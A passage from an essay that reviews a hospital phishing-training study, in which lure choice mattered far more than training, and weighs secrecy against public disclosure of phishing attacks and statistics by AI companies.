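Employees received one message each month, in different orders, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the messages. Without a control group, a company that sent a hard-to-spot message in January and an obvious one in June could wrongly credit its training for the improvement.

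Click rates depended heavily on the lure. A message about the recipient's Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. If ten people received the password message and each had the average chance of clicking, the probability of at least one click would be about 17% (1 − 0.982¹⁰). For the vacation message, it would be about 97% (1 − 0.692¹⁰). Outsiders would therefore learn very little from a company that published a low click rate without describing the message.

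In the first month, 9.7% of the hospital's employees clicked on a phishing message. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, so many employees who avoided one message clicked on a later one. Only 3.5% had clicked four or more times, so retraining a few careless people could not have solved the problem.

Training had much less effect than the choice of lure. On average, the trained groups' click rates were 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The title of the university's summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, is slightly too strong, because the training pages reduced clicks a little.

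The effect was small partly because few people used the training. More than half of the sessions on the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than 24%. Those who finished the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later message. The training may have worked, or people who finish a training page may be more careful anyway.

Ho and colleagues studied existing training, so their results don't rule out more effective training. They also counted any click as a failure, although some employees who clicked might have become suspicious before typing a password. The hospital had set its email filters to let the messages through, so the figures measure what people do once a message arrives. The data did not include whether employees reported a message or how quickly.

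Engineers at an AI company may be more or less cautious than hospital staff, so the percentages don't transfer directly. An AI company could still run the same test on its own employees, and also record reports and response times.

### The arguments for secrecy and disclosure

Companies that keep attacks secret deny attackers feedback. A phisher can often see whether someone clicked a link, but not whether the company noticed, which filter stopped a message or which other accounts investigators have connected to the attack. Disclosing these details can help the attacker do better next time. For example, when OpenAI revealed that its controls had kept the SweetSpecter emails out of corporate inboxes, it also gave future attackers a reason to try personal addresses.

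Attackers adapt to public information, but not always quickly. OpenAI described a scam network that removed long dashes from its text, or asked ChatGPT to do so, after months of online discussion about long dashes as a sign of AI writing. The SugarGh0st operators, however, kept using a control domain after it was exposed.

Disclosure lets other potential targets check whether the same attacker has approached them. It can also help companies investigate activity on their own services. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts whose activity matched published research on a Chinese-speaking phishing group. At least one was registered with an email address that the group had reportedly used for phishing. OpenAI also used a report by Anthropic to connect an influence operation on Claude with one that OpenAI had already disrupted, and it thanked its peers for their "timely and detailed reporting".

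Companies can share technical details privately, which warns others while revealing less to the attacker. OpenAI says it shared such details with industry partners after several of its investigations. But private sharing doesn't reach people outside those groups. Jason Saayman, the axios maintainer, recognised how the attackers had deceived him from a public Google report. Alex Engler and other policy experts also need warnings that don't depend on belonging to an industry group.

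The argument for secrecy is strongest for detection methods and for details of attacks still under investigation. It is weak for yearly totals, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning, months later, how many phishing messages a company's employees received, clicked on and reported. UC San Diego Health allowed researchers to name it and publish more detail than that, including which lures worked best.

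Concern about reputation is probably a bigger obstacle. The first AI company to publish honest figures would look worse than rivals that published none, even if its staff were more careful. Requiring all AI companies to publish them would remove that disadvantage. According to Cooley, New York's new office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it may be able to require such figures without a new law.
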